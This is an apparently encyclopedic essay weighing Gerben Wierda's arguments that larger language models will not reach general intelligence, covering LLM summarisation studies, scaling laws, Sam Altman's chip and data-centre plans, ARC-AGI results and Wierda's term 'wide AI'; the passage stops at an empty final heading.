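# Gerben Wierda on scaling, artificial general intelligence and Sam Altman's ambitions

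## Wierda's background and his account of how language models work

Gerben Wierda (born 1961) is a Dutch IT architect who argues that large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, will not become generally intelligent by growing larger. According to Iasa Global's *Gerben Wierda*, a profile on the site of an association of IT architects, he was lead architect of the Dutch judiciary and head of forensic IT at the Dutch Forensic Institute before he joined APG, a company that manages about 500 billion euros for Dutch pension funds. He has written two books. *Mastering ArchiMate* teaches a modelling language for describing an organisation's processes and computer systems. According to EAPAD's *Gerben Wierda*, *Chess and the Art of Enterprise Architecture* disputes the assumptions behind the usual ways of managing large IT landscapes, which have not solved the old problems in thirty years.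 He began explaining language models to business audiences on 10 October 2023, with a talk at a European conference on enterprise architecture. He wanted to fill the gap between technical explanations, which most people do not need, and reports of the results, "good, bad, or imagined" (Wierda, 2023).

Wierda had already called ChatGPT a dead end in an opinion piece for the Dutch IT magazine Computable, written just after the programmers' site Stack Overflow banned ChatGPT's answers. A reader suspected he was frustrated, since the byline described him as a former employee of a language technology company. Wierda replied that the company, BSO/Language Technology, had pioneered statistical methods in the Netherlands and that the methods had worked well for their purpose. So he objects to the idea that intelligence will come out of statistical language processing, not to the methods themselves.

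Two terms recur in everything he has written on the subject since. Scaling means improving models by increasing their parameters (explained below), their training data or the computing power behind them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with the general ability of a human mind, though definitions differ and much of the dispute depends on whose definition is used. Wierda doubts that scaling leads to AGI. That doubt led to his commentary on the multi-trillion-dollar chip plan attributed to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, his proposal to call current systems "wide AI", and his comparison of the excitement about AI to tulip speculation. He bases all of this on his account of what a model does when it writes.

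### How a model produces text

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict the next token in a text, and it writes by repeating that prediction. A token can be a word, part of a word or a single character, as Google's *LLMs* explains. Given the prompt "In this novel the capital of France is Lyon. The president lives in", the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the program picks one, usually a likely one. If it picks "Lyon", it adds that to the end of the text and runs the model again. Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* describes the same loop and attributes the text's coherence to it, since each new word depends on the words before it.

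Two things go into every prediction. The parameters are the numbers inside the model, billions of them, that training sets and that hold what the model has taken from its training data. The context is the text the model has before it, meaning the user's prompt plus the model's own output so far. In symbols, the model computes

$$p_\theta(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $x_1, \dots, x_t$ for the tokens of the context. The parameters normally stay fixed while someone uses the model. Only the context changes.

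In Computable, Wierda explained language models by comparing them to the word suggestions on a phone keyboard. Repeatedly accepting the suggested word produces a sentence. After "hele" ("whole") his phone offered "tijd" ("time"), because "de hele tijd" is a common phrase, and after "tijd" it offered "en" ("and"), because "tijd en zin" ("time and inclination") is common too. The sentence went on to mention a museum and then "a different way of working". ChatGPT, he wrote, uses the same method with much more data and statistics. This produces well-formed sentences that fit the question, but he warned that an answer that fits is not necessarily reliable. On his account, the meaning of the words plays no real part in the process.

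The comparison describes the loop correctly but understates how much goes into each prediction. A phone keyboard works from a few preceding words, whereas an LLM can draw on tens of thousands of tokens, using a mechanism called attention to weigh which of them matter for the next one. Saying that an LLM "predicts the next token" also leaves open how the network does it. To predict reliably what follows "417 × 38 =", for any pair of numbers, a system has to do something equivalent to multiplying. A commenter under the article made the related complaint that ChatGPT had also learned from human feedback on its answers, which the commenter counted as adding knowledge and not merely data. The phone example therefore can't show that LLMs lack understanding, though none of these points shows that they have it.

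### Parameters against context

More usefully, Wierda claims that parameters and context both shape each output and can favour different ones. The formula already shows that both play a part. In the example of the novel they conflict, because most of what a model has absorbed about France favours "Paris", while the context favours "Lyon". A capable model will nearly always write "Lyon" here, because the context is short and explicit. The outcome is less certain with a long document in which the unusual statement is on page 31 and the rest resembles many other documents on the subject.

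On this account, a language model's summaries should tend to leave out whatever is peculiar to the document, which is often the reason for reading it. If a text says what texts on its subject usually say, the two influences agree, and a summary that relies on the parameters will still look right. If the text makes an unusual proposal, the parameters steer the summary towards what people commonly write about the subject, and the proposal is left out.

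### The pension papers

Wierda published his test of this on his site in May 2024. He asked ChatGPT to summarise a 50-page Dutch paper on pensions. The summary left out the paper's main proposal, a council of stakeholders, which takes up about a quarter of the text. Wierda also tried a second pension paper and ran trials with Gemini, Google's model. He concluded that ChatGPT does not summarise at all. The July 2024 blog entry *When ChatGPT summarises, it actually does nothing of the kind* takes its title from his post. It quotes him as writing that ChatGPT "instead shortens the text", and that the difference is fundamental. The entry uses the post's original wording; Wierda later made corrections to the post, including an edit in September 2024.

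The post persuaded some technically minded readers. A networking blogger had thought summarizing was perhaps the one interesting use for LLMs, but gave up the idea after reading Wierda (*Worth Reading*, 2024). The July entry warned newsrooms that AI-written takeaways could easily miss an article's main points.

The test's one strength as evidence is that Wierda works for a pension manager and could tell what the paper was about, which a casual user relying on the summary could not. But it consists of a few trials on models from 2024, and the only judge knew which text the machine had written. Because the program picks tokens partly by chance, a second run on the same paper might have included the council. Another possible explanation is that the chat product passed only parts of the long file to the model, so the missing proposal was never in its context. In that case, the fault would lie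 in the software around the model.

### What larger studies found

Later and larger studies mostly support the complaint about omissions, but not the claim that models do "nothing of the kind". The study closest in time to Wierda's test concerns distortion. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee, in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), looked for summaries that made a conclusion broader than the original, as when "the drug helped the patients in this trial" becomes "the drug helps patients". Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* reports that the study covered ten models and almost 5,000 summaries, and found inaccurate conclusions in up to 73% of cases. For 100 medical articles, the researchers compared summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with human-written ones from a medical digest.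 The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the machine summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The human summaries did not differ significantly from the articles themselves.

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (June 2026) compared human summaries with those of five newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Human annotators scored each summary from 1 to 5, using five collections of texts that included very long documents and material in several languages. The human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than the models' on informativeness and faithfulness, but 0.13 to 0.25 points lower than GPT's and Claude's on coherence. Because existing human summaries may have been in the models' training data, the researchers also had new ones written. With these, the human lead on informativeness and faithfulness grew in every collection.

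Half a point on a five-point scale is a real deficit, and it is where Wierda would expect it. But a system that merely shortened text without regard to what matters would have a far larger deficit. The lead on coherence fits his older warning that readers take well-formed sentences as a sign of intelligence, since a summary can read better than a person's but include less of the source's content.

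*Gavel* (2026), which studies summaries of long legal cases, is the closest match to the pension paper on omissions. It found that models leave out key information more often than they invent it. For the longest cases, of 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, every model wrote much shorter summaries than people did. For cases between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, about the length of a 50-page paper or a little longer, the models came close to human length. GPT-5, however, often wrote more than 900 words even for the shorter cases, which was longer than the human summaries. So "it shortens" is true of some models at some lengths of text, and how much a model shortens seems to be at least partly something its makers can change.

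Hospital records give the most recent numbers. In *OmitEHR* (2026), published in November, a detection program proposed the ten likeliest omissions in each of 25 LLM-written summaries of hospital stays, and two clinicians judged all 250 independently. At least one clinician considered 141 of them clinically meaningful, and both agreed on 71. In 24 of the 25 summaries there was at least one omission that both confirmed. Doctors leave things out as well, so this doesn't show that the fault is peculiar to machines, but it does show that the fault has survived well past 2024. The disagreement is worth noticing too. Of the items that one expert or the other thought important, the two agreed on only half, which is a reason for caution about any test with one judge. (A proposal that takes up a quarter of a paper is hardly a borderline case, though, and on that point Wierda's verdict seems safe.)

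### From errors to a lack of understanding

Wierda wants more from the test than a warning about summaries. His argument, in outline, runs as follows:

1. Summarising a text requires understanding it, since the summariser has to pick out what matters.
2. ChatGPT shortened the pension paper and missed what mattered.
3. Therefore ChatGPT does not understand what it reads.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because premise 1 makes understanding necessary for a good summary, while the argument needs it to be sufficient. People who understand a paper still summarize it poorly when they are hurried or misjudge what the reader wants. Asking a model directly about the proposal is a better test. If the model left the council out of its summary but its answer describes the proposed body and who would sit on it, then the proposal did register and the fault lies in what the model selected. If the answer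 contains only generalities about pensions, Wierda's reading becomes much more plausible.

Under premise 1, only something that understands a text can summarise it well, so every good summary by a machine also counts as evidence of understanding. Wierda could answer that models sometimes produce good summaries by other means, but then summarising well does not require understanding, and a bad summary is only weak evidence that a model lacks it.

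A more defensible version of the argument treats the errors as clues to a mechanism. If models drop what is unusual in a document and keep, or supply, what is usual for its subject, that would suggest that the parameters override the context, and it would be hard to reconcile with understanding that particular text. The overgeneralised medical conclusions are compatible with this explanation, but equally compatible with training that rewards confident, readable answers. Separating the two would require a test that none of the studies above included, in which the main proposal of one document is written in a conventional and an eccentric version of the same length, to see whether models omit the eccentric one more often.

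Another argument for Wierda's conclusion does not depend on errors. An article in ACM Queue, following the linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues, argues that an LLM learns only from signs, that meaning lies beyond words and their arrangement, and that a model therefore cannot understand, however good its output. Whether the argument is right is a question for the philosophy of language, and better summaries would not refute it. Wierda's piece in Computable is close to this position, since it attributes the lack of intelligence partly to the data but mainly to the system's design.

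Researchers who study reasoning models, which are LLMs trained to produce long intermediate text before they answer, face the same gap between output and process. Wierda regards that text as one more layer of approximation, "Sometimes powerful. Always costly." Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports a study of openly available reasoning models in which 30% to 60% of the "thinking steps" had minimal causal effect on the answers to mathematics questions. A right answer therefore does not prove that the displayed reasoning produced it. Wierda's test also supplies only answers, and a wrong or incomplete one does not prove that the model lacked anything like understanding. His case against scaling has to rest on his argument about how LLMs are designed, because an argument based on their errors weakens whenever a new model makes fewer of them.

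## Altman's chip plan and the limits of scaling

Wierda's argument about the cost of scaling does not depend on any particular error. He made it in February 2024, days after the Wall Street Journal reported that Sam Altman wanted to raise 5 to 7 trillion dollars to make AI chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman seeks $5 to $7 trillion*, Altman wanted to fund a network of factories run by established chip manufacturers rather than start a chip company. The factories would supply other companies as well as OpenAI.

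Anton Shilov, a writer for the same site, compared the sum with worldwide chip sales of $527 billion in 2023. Fortune's *Sam Altman’s $7 trillion AI chip dream* (2024) put the upper figure at about 13 times a year's sales. Chipmakers were spending just under $100 billion a year on factory equipment, so even $5 trillion would have paid for about fifty years of equipment at that rate.

Altman never confirmed the number, which came from the newspaper's sources, but he does believe that AI needs far more hardware. The day before the report, he posted that the world needs more AI infrastructure (chip factories, energy and data centres) than people plan to build, and that OpenAI would try to help. The Algorithmic Bridge's *5 Reasons For Altman's Bold $7 Trillion Bet* reproduces the post. After the report, he joked "why not 8", according to The Decoder's *The trillion-dollar question*. On Lex Fridman's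 podcast that March, he said he had never claimed to be raising 7 trillion dollars and had made the joke in response to misinformation.

Some critics thought the price was too high. The chip designer Jim Keller replied that he could do the job for less than a trillion, with a more efficient supply chain and better chips. Others, according to The Algorithmic Bridge, took the price as a sign that GPUs, the processors that run most AI, are the wrong architecture. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the software engineer Grady Booch make a broader complaint, about the models themselves. In *AGI will not happen in your lifetime*, they agree that "scale is not enough", although they expect AGI at very different times.

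### Wierda's argument

Wierda published *Will Sam Altman's $7 Trillion AI Plan Rescue AI?* on 13 February 2024. Reader comments on Marcus's blog link to the article and give its main point. Wierda probably wrote them, since they also link to several of his other articles. In one comment, the writer holds that OpenAI's last real paper on GPT had already made clear that the returns to scaling are "log, or even log-log, or even log-log-log". Under another post, where a reader had asked whether performance rises only with the logarithm of the data, a comment adds that "the parameter volume seems to scale even worse".

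If performance rises with the logarithm of size, every tenfold increase in parameters adds the same number of points to a score. "Log-log" is more ambiguous. It can mean a power law, which is a straight line on a chart with two logarithmic axes and is what OpenAI's researchers had found for prediction error. It could also mean the logarithm of a logarithm, in which case performance improves far more slowly. Going from a thousand parameters to a million would then help as much as going from a million to a trillion, and the next equal gain would take $10^{24}$ parameters. The third "log" suggests the second reading, since a chart like this has no third axis, though it may only be there for emphasis.

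To get from poor returns to a verdict on the chip plan, the argument needs something like this:

1. Each equal gain in an LLM's performance requires multiplying its size.
2. The models of 2024 were many such gains short of general intelligence.
3. Enlarging them that far would cost more than anyone can pay, 7 trillion dollars included.
4. Enlarging the model is the only way to obtain the gains.
5. Therefore Altman's trillions will not produce AGI.

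The comments directly support only premise 1, and they are in tension with premise 4. In one of them, the writer says that OpenAI and Google know about the poor returns and are therefore "engineering the hell *around* the models" instead of supersizing them. If that engineering works, performance can improve without larger models. Wierda could reply that it works around the models' limits without removing them, but the argument would then need a reason beyond cost why systems built that way can't be generally intelligent.

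### How steep the curve is

Premise 1 is well supported. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and fitted a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's prediction error (its loss) to its size, data or computing power. For size, where data is plentiful, it is

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $N_c$ is a fitted constant. The following illustration is not Wierda's. To halve the loss, $N$ has to grow by a factor of $2^{1/0.076}$, which is about 9,100. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, so a model with half its loss would need about 1.6 quadrillion. If the exponent were 0.15 instead, the factor would be about 100. Doubling the exponent cuts the required size about ninetyfold, so anyone who extends the curve far beyond the models that produced it is relying heavily on one small fitted number.

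Halving the whole loss may not even be possible. Text is partly unpredictable (no model can know what a novelist will name a character), and Kaplan's formula has no floor. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted one that does:

$$L(N, D) = 1.69 + \frac{A}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.28}}$$

Here $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $A$ and $B$ are constants. Halving the part above the floor takes about 8 times the parameters and 12 times the data, so roughly 90 times the computing power. The next halving takes another factor of 90. Returns still diminish, but a factor of 90 is within a large company's reach, unlike a factor of 9,100.

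### Why loss is not task accuracy

Loss measures how well a model predicts words. It is the average of $-\log p$ over all the tokens in a test text, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Meyer points out in *The Trillion Dollar Chart* that nobody designed loss to measure intelligence, and researchers only later found that the two are related.

Task performance need not improve smoothly as loss falls. Suppose a task takes twenty steps and fails if any step is wrong. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the task in 12% of attempts. At 95% per step it finishes 36%, and at 99% it finishes 82%. A gain of nine percentage points per step therefore takes the model from nearly useless to fairly dependable. On other tasks the score may barely move as loss falls, because the hard part depends on a handful of tokens that hardly affect the average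 loss.

This makes it risky to extrapolate benchmark scores by model size. *Predictions for GPT-N* did so with GPT-3's results and found that about half the tested skills would probably gain little from larger models. Among them was HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the sensible continuation of a short scene. GPT-3 had scored 79%. GPT-4 scored 95% in 2023, which cut the errors by more than three quarters. (OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, so how much of this came from size is anyone's guess.)

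*Extrapolating GPT-N performance* points out that OpenAI trained the small versions of GPT-3 on the same 300 billion tokens as the largest one, which is inefficient for small models. A curve through their scores therefore shows only the effect of size, not the best result possible with a given amount of computing power. The analysis instead fits accuracy against loss, then uses Kaplan's scaling laws to estimate how loss will fall. This method is better, but its results are subject to the uncertainty of both steps.

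### Ways to improve a model without enlarging it

Premise 4 has held up worst. Hoffmann's team tested it almost directly by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, with as much computing power as DeepMind had used for Gopher, a model four times that size. Chinchilla was trained on far more text and outperformed Gopher on most tests. Better methods also help. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI estimated that the computing power required for a fixed level of performance in image recognition had halved every 16 months.

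The larger change came with reasoning models. Developers train these with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The models also write out intermediate text, which takes more inference compute, the computing power used to answer. Neither the training nor the extra inference compute requires more parameters. Premise 4 requires only that scores rise, whether or not the intermediate text amounts to reasoning.

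Raising them takes much more computing power, though. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord examined OpenAI's charts for its first reasoning model, o1. He estimated that raising the score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80% took roughly 100 times the inference compute. Getting the same improvement from reinforcement learning took about 10,000 times the training compute. A later OpenAI model, o3, shows a similar pattern. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in December 2024 that o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, at a lower compute setting and 87.5% with 172 times the computing power, which about halved its errors.

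Diminishing returns appear again in the methods that were supposed to get around them, so Wierda deserves some credit. A company also pays to train a model only once, however many people use it, but pays for inference compute on every question. A hundredfold increase in inference compute can be sensible for a valuable proof but absurd for a request to reword an email.

### What a generation costs

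For comparison, Scott Alexander's *Sam Altman Wants $7 Trillion*, on Astral Codex Ten, estimates the cost of the older route, in which each generation is simply a much bigger training run. It estimates that each version of GPT costs about 30 times as much as the last, which puts GPT-6 at $75 billion. At that rate, GPT-7 would cost over $2 trillion and GPT-8 about $67 trillion, more than half of the world's annual economic output. Seven trillion dollars would therefore pay for GPT-7 but fall far short of the cost of GPT-8.

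Besides money, he saw power and training data as obstacles. GPT-7 would need as much power as fifteen plants the size of the Three Gorges Dam, the largest hydroelectric plant in the world, and most of that power would be needed close to the data centre. Training data has to grow too, in theory with the square root of computing power, but in practice it had grown faster, from 300 billion tokens for GPT-3 to between 6 and 13 trillion for GPT-4. That growth also counts against the suggestion in the comments that the labs had stopped supersizing, because the training runs got much bigger whatever happened to the number of parameters.

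Under Kaplan's law for computing power, which has an exponent of about 0.05, thirty times the computing power lowers the loss by about 16%. The strongest case against the chip plan is that spending 2 trillion dollars on this reduction is hard to justify unless it brings abilities worth far more.

Alexander's estimate is best read as the cost of scaling up if nothing but size changes. It leaves out cheaper chips and better methods, and factories and data centres outlast any single model. OpenAI released models under the name GPT-6 in 2026, but the name does not show how much computing power they required, so the release neither confirms nor refutes the $75 billion figure.

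### Progress since the forecast

*From GPT-4 to AGI*, a June 2024 essay in former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* series, makes the opposite forecast from much the same history. It attributes a decade of progress to "consistent trends in scaling up deep learning" and predicts that the trends will continue. It says models have repeatedly acquired abilities that sceptics said they would not.

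Results since then support Aschenbrenner on the pace of progress. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled person if a model can complete it half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026 METR reported up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks. It found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with its early 2025 estimate of seven months. The figure does not measure general intelligence, because the tasks are mostly software and a model needs to succeed only half the time. But growth this fast is hard to reconcile with the idea that the field has run out of ways to improve.

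Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many disciplines, rose just as fast. When Long Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, the best model scored 8%. Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. That model had access to tools, the kind of engineering around the model that the comments describe. Neither result shows how much of the gain came from larger models, so a defender of Wierda can accept both and still argue that size alone would not have produced them.

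Diminishing returns are compatible with all this, as a little algebra shows. Suppose a score $S$ rises only with the logarithm of computing power $C$, and computing power grows exponentially at rate $g$:

$$S = a + b \ln C, \qquad C = C_0 e^{gt} \quad\Rightarrow\quad S = a + b \ln C_0 + bgt$$

The score then rises by the same amount every year. Each point takes more computing power than the last, but progress stops only when computing power stops growing or the score reaches its maximum. Wierda's premise 1 can therefore be entirely correct while the models keep improving, for as long as someone pays for the additional computing power.

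Growth in computing power has slowed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's inputs, estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. In the formula above, that would about halve the yearly gain from hardware. METR's time horizons grew faster over the same period. The comparison is rough, since chip sales don't directly measure the computing power that goes into a model, but it suggests that better methods have made up for the slower growth in hardware, at least on software tasks.

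Whether returns to computing power diminish also depends on the unit used to measure progress. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold a year, far faster than chip sales, so returns measured in hours don't appear to diminish. On a logarithmic scale, the same progress is a straight line. Nobody knows which unit corresponds to distance from a human mind, so neither premise 2 nor the price of AGI can be given a number.

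### From 7 trillion to a gigawatt a week

A large part of the dispute is therefore about how long the spending can grow, and Altman's ambitions did not shrink after 2024. In January 2025 he joined President Trump and the heads of SoftBank and Oracle to present Stargate, a $500 billion plan for data centres described in *OpenAI’s Stargate may be tech’s biggest gamble ever* (Goldman, 2025). That August he told reporters to expect OpenAI to spend "trillions of dollars" on data centres, according to Fortune (2025). In October he announced 30 gigawatts of computing resources costing $1.4 trillion and said he eventually wanted to be able to add a gigawatt every week, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI plans to build infrastructure of tomorrow* (2025).

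The October plan costs about $47 billion per gigawatt. At that price, building a gigawatt a week would cost $2.4 trillion a year, and three years of it would exceed the $7 trillion that had sounded absurd in 2024. Altman would presumably count on building more cheaply by then.

According to Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, single sites of 1 to 5 gigawatts are likely to be feasible by 2030, and power and chip production are two of the main constraints on scaling. The largest AI data centre in operation in September 2026, Colossus 2, had an estimated 946 megawatts for its computers, so 30 gigawatts is roughly 32 sites of that size. Building them would be a vast programme but would require no new physics, and the 30-gigawatt figure supports premise 3 less than Alexander's dams did.

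In 2026 Altman said that a new architecture remains to be found, which puts him closer to Booch and Wierda than his chip plan would suggest. How close depends on whether he thinks AGI requires a new architecture or would only arrive sooner with one. If AGI does require one, Wierda was right that enlarging today's models would never be enough, however much was spent. The data centres would still not be a mistake, because a new kind of model would also need hardware, and researchers need a great deal of computing power to find out which designs work.

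## Wide AI and the requirements of general intelligence

Wierda proposes his own name for today's models in the post "Let's call GPT and Friends: 'Wide AI' (and not 'AGI')". Two events led to the post. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did very well on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles meant to measure general intelligence. A few weeks later, Altman wrote on his blog that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". Wierda thought such claims might come from confusion about "learning".

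OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Wierda is asking about real intelligence, the kind people have. A system could do most paid work without having that kind of intelligence, so Altman could keep his promise of AGI without refuting Wierda.

### ARC-AGI and o3

The software engineer François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be to fill every enclosed area with yellow, or to move the largest shape to the left edge. The solver has to work out the rule from the examples and apply it to a new grid. Since the rule changes from puzzle to puzzle, memorised answers should not help.

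Language models were very bad at this for years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to Chollet's statement on o3, which the programmer Simon Willison (2024) reproduces. o3's 75.7% was therefore a sudden jump. Chollet saw in o3 an ability to adapt to new tasks that no earlier GPT model had shown.

This ability was expensive. Willison reports in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* that the cheaper of o3's two settings scored 82.8% on the 400 public puzzles and cost $6,677, or about $17 a puzzle. OpenAI did not disclose the cost of the other setting, which used roughly 172 times the computing power and scored 91.5%. If the cost rose in proportion, that run cost about $1.1 million, or $2,900 a puzzle.

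OpenAI had also trained o3 on the benchmark's public training puzzles. The forum post *ARC-AGI is a genuine AGI test but o3 cheated :(* objects that the test is meaningful only if neither the solutions nor the rules for finding them are in the training data. "Cheated" seems too strong, because the organisers publish those puzzles for training and score models on different ones. Still, someone who has practised on hundreds of puzzles knows better than a newcomer what kinds of rule to expect. The score therefore reflects both preparation and the ability to adapt, and nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each contributed.

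Chollet did not think the result showed AGI either. In a January 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), he said that passing the test shows "non-zero fluid intelligence" but reveals little about how close a system is to human intelligence. He granted, though, that o3 had something beyond memorised skill.

A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025. Willison (2025) records that LLMs without reasoning training scored 0% at launch, although at least two people had solved each task within two attempts. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* (2025) reports that o3 scored about 3% at its medium setting, against 60% for an average person. By December 2025 the top scores were 40 to 50%, according to a press article that wjfox and funkervogt reposted in *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*. Scores on other benchmarks have risen so fast in the year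 since that these figures are surely out of date, and it would be unwise in late 2026 to cite ARC-AGI-2 as a test that models can't do.

In the same article, Chollet says he believes OpenAI spent "tens of millions" on computing power in 2025 to train for ARC-AGI-2, using the public puzzles to generate more. He calls this "preemptive brute forcing", an attempt to guess every possible task in advance. If he is right, a rich company can buy a high score on any type of puzzle for which it has samples. This is about the best evidence there is for distinguishing wide AI from general intelligence, because the method only works for types of task that somebody thought of beforehand.

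### Narrow, wide and general AI

Narrow AI does one kind of task. Deep Blue could beat the world chess champion but could not play draughts. Wierda places ChatGPT and similar systems between narrow AI and AGI. He calls them wide AI, which handles many kinds of task without being generally intelligent.

Wide AI is a useful category between narrow and general because people long treated breadth as a sign of generality. When every program was narrow, one that could discuss tax law, write a sonnet and debug software would have seemed to have a mind. LLMs get that breadth from training on text about nearly everything. But if "wide" only meant "fewer tasks than general", a wide system could become general just by adding tasks. Wierda therefore needs a difference in kind, and he looks for it in learning, reasoning and imagination.

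Erik Larson, a critic of AI hype who doesn't mention Wierda, explains the difference another way. In Mind Matters' *Wide AI, While Still Just Automation, Is a Genuine Advance* (2025), he argues that to build any AI system, engineers must represent a problem in a form that a computer can use, such as tokens, and then specify a finite series of operations on it. Larson holds that both steps remove the open-endedness a mind needs, however wide the resulting system is. His argument is too broad, because a program that simulated a brain cell by cell would also have a representation and a specification. It would therefore rule out general intelligence on any computer, whereas Wierda's claim is about GPT and its relatives. Larson also took the disappointing release of GPT-5 as evidence that scaling had reached its limits, but the models of 2026 have not supported that conclusion.

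Other people have named the same systems differently. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI at work, suggested "Jagged AGI" for o3 and Gemini 2.5 (quoted in Willison, 2025). He meant that they are superhuman in some areas and so unreliable in others that users often need expertise to know which is which. Marcus calls them "broad, shallow intelligence", which a reader of his blog thought a good description of systems with "zero common sense". Wierda's "wide" means the same as Marcus's "broad", but his term is safer because it makes no claim about depth, whereas "shallow" looks wrong when a model settles a famous open problem.

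The scale itself may also be flawed. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* criticises the usual view that narrow AI, human-level AGI and superintelligence lie along a single line. A model that outperforms most mathematicians but fails at something a child can do has no obvious place on that line, even if a category called "wide" is added.

### What "learning" covers

The word "learning" covers several processes. Training changes a model's parameters, whereas anything the model learns from its context is lost when that context is gone. A person learns from a few examples and retains what they learned.

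In an ARC puzzle, o3 finds a rule from a handful of examples, which looks like human learning. But if it is given the same puzzle the next day, it has to start again, at a cost of another $17. Concluding from the score that o3 learns as people do confuses adapting within a context with lasting learning. The distinction also matters for Altman's definition of AGI, because an employee needs to retain what they learn from one day to the next.

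It is less clear how much this implies about intelligence. People with severe amnesia can't form lasting memories, yet they can still reason and hold a conversation, so lasting learning isn't necessary for intelligence at a given moment. AI agents can also save notes to a file and read them later. Their parameters don't change, but the system behaves differently because of what happened earlier. These notes are often a poor substitute for learning today, as Wierda could object, but that makes the difference between them one of degree.

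### Whether reasoning models reason

Wierda makes his most developed claim about what models lack in "Generative AI 'reasoning models' don't reason, even if it seems they do". In his summary, reasoning models "add a certain depth" but also "add nothing at all", or at least no reasoning. He says they add another "level of indirection" to the approximation. In programming, indirection means reaching something through something else, such as looking up where a number is stored before fetching it.

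A formula makes the idea more exact, although it isn't Wierda's. Call the question $q$, the intermediate text $z$ and the answer $a$. Then

$$p(a \mid q) = \sum_z p(z \mid q)\, p(a \mid q, z)$$

An ordinary LLM goes straight from a question $q$ to an answer $a$. A reasoning model first generates some intermediate text $z$, then predicts the answer with $z$ in its context. The same network performs both steps by the same next-token method, so in that sense Wierda is correct that nothing new has been added. Quanta Magazine quotes a similar view, "There is no extra magic," from Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who studies these models.

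Writing out intermediate steps can still make a large difference. A network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can do one after another before it has to produce a token. A model that must answer 417 × 38 immediately has to fit the whole calculation within those layers. If it first writes 12,510 (for 417 × 30) and 3,336 (for 417 × 8), it only has to add them to get 15,846. The chain of operations can grow with the amount of intermediate text the model is allowed to write.

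As an argument, Wierda's claim needs these premises:

1. A reasoning model produces its intermediate text by approximating the text that reasoning would produce.
2. Approximating the text of reasoning is not reasoning.
3. Therefore reasoning models do not reason.

Wierda supports premise 1 by describing how the models work, and few specialists would dispute it. Marcus, in an interview with Leah Hoffmann, likewise describes neural networks, in their usual use, as function approximators. The argument depends mainly on premise 2, which Wierda states in his summary without defending. Kempt and Lavie (2026) reject this premise in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* They argue that AI models have shown that many reasoning tasks do not require reasoning as the older view defines it, a symbolic process that leads from one stage of understanding to another.

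Premise 2 is also awkward for Wierda in particular, because he describes human intelligence as mostly "mental automation", which is fast and efficient but "quick and dirty". If people reason that way, showing that a model works by approximation can't settle whether it reasons. He would have to say what people do besides approximate.

### Imagination and self-driving cars

Wierda's best candidate for a requirement of general intelligence is imagination. In "The key to real intelligence might be imagination", a short article first published on LinkedIn, he gives it a key role in intelligence. He thinks this may mean that self-driving cars need true intelligence, and not just reactions to their sensors. He words both claims tentatively ("might", "may"), presenting imagination as a conjecture rather than an established requirement.

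It's a sensible conjecture. When a ball rolls into the road, a good driver brakes because a child might follow. No sensor has registered a child, so the driver has to imagine one.

Self-driving cars have cast some doubt on Wierda's view that driving requires imagination. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, has carried paying passengers in driverless cars in several American cities for years. Its software predicts what other road users may do next and plans around the possibilities. Either this counts as imagination, in which case a fairly narrow system has some, or driving needs less imagination than Wierda thought. He could answer that the cars keep to areas the company has prepared and that people help them remotely when they get stuck, and nobody has built a car that drives anywhere a person can. But then his example would support only a claim about the last few per cent of driving.

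The word "imagination" is also hard to define. *Imagination─intelligence, a direct flight*, an essay on the philosophy-of-imagination blog The Junkyard, counts up to twelve senses of the term and finds no agreed definition of intelligence either. Picturing a child behind a parked car is a different ability from inventing a new mathematical object, and by late 2026 inventing such objects looked less exclusively human than picturing the child.

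### The proofs of 2026

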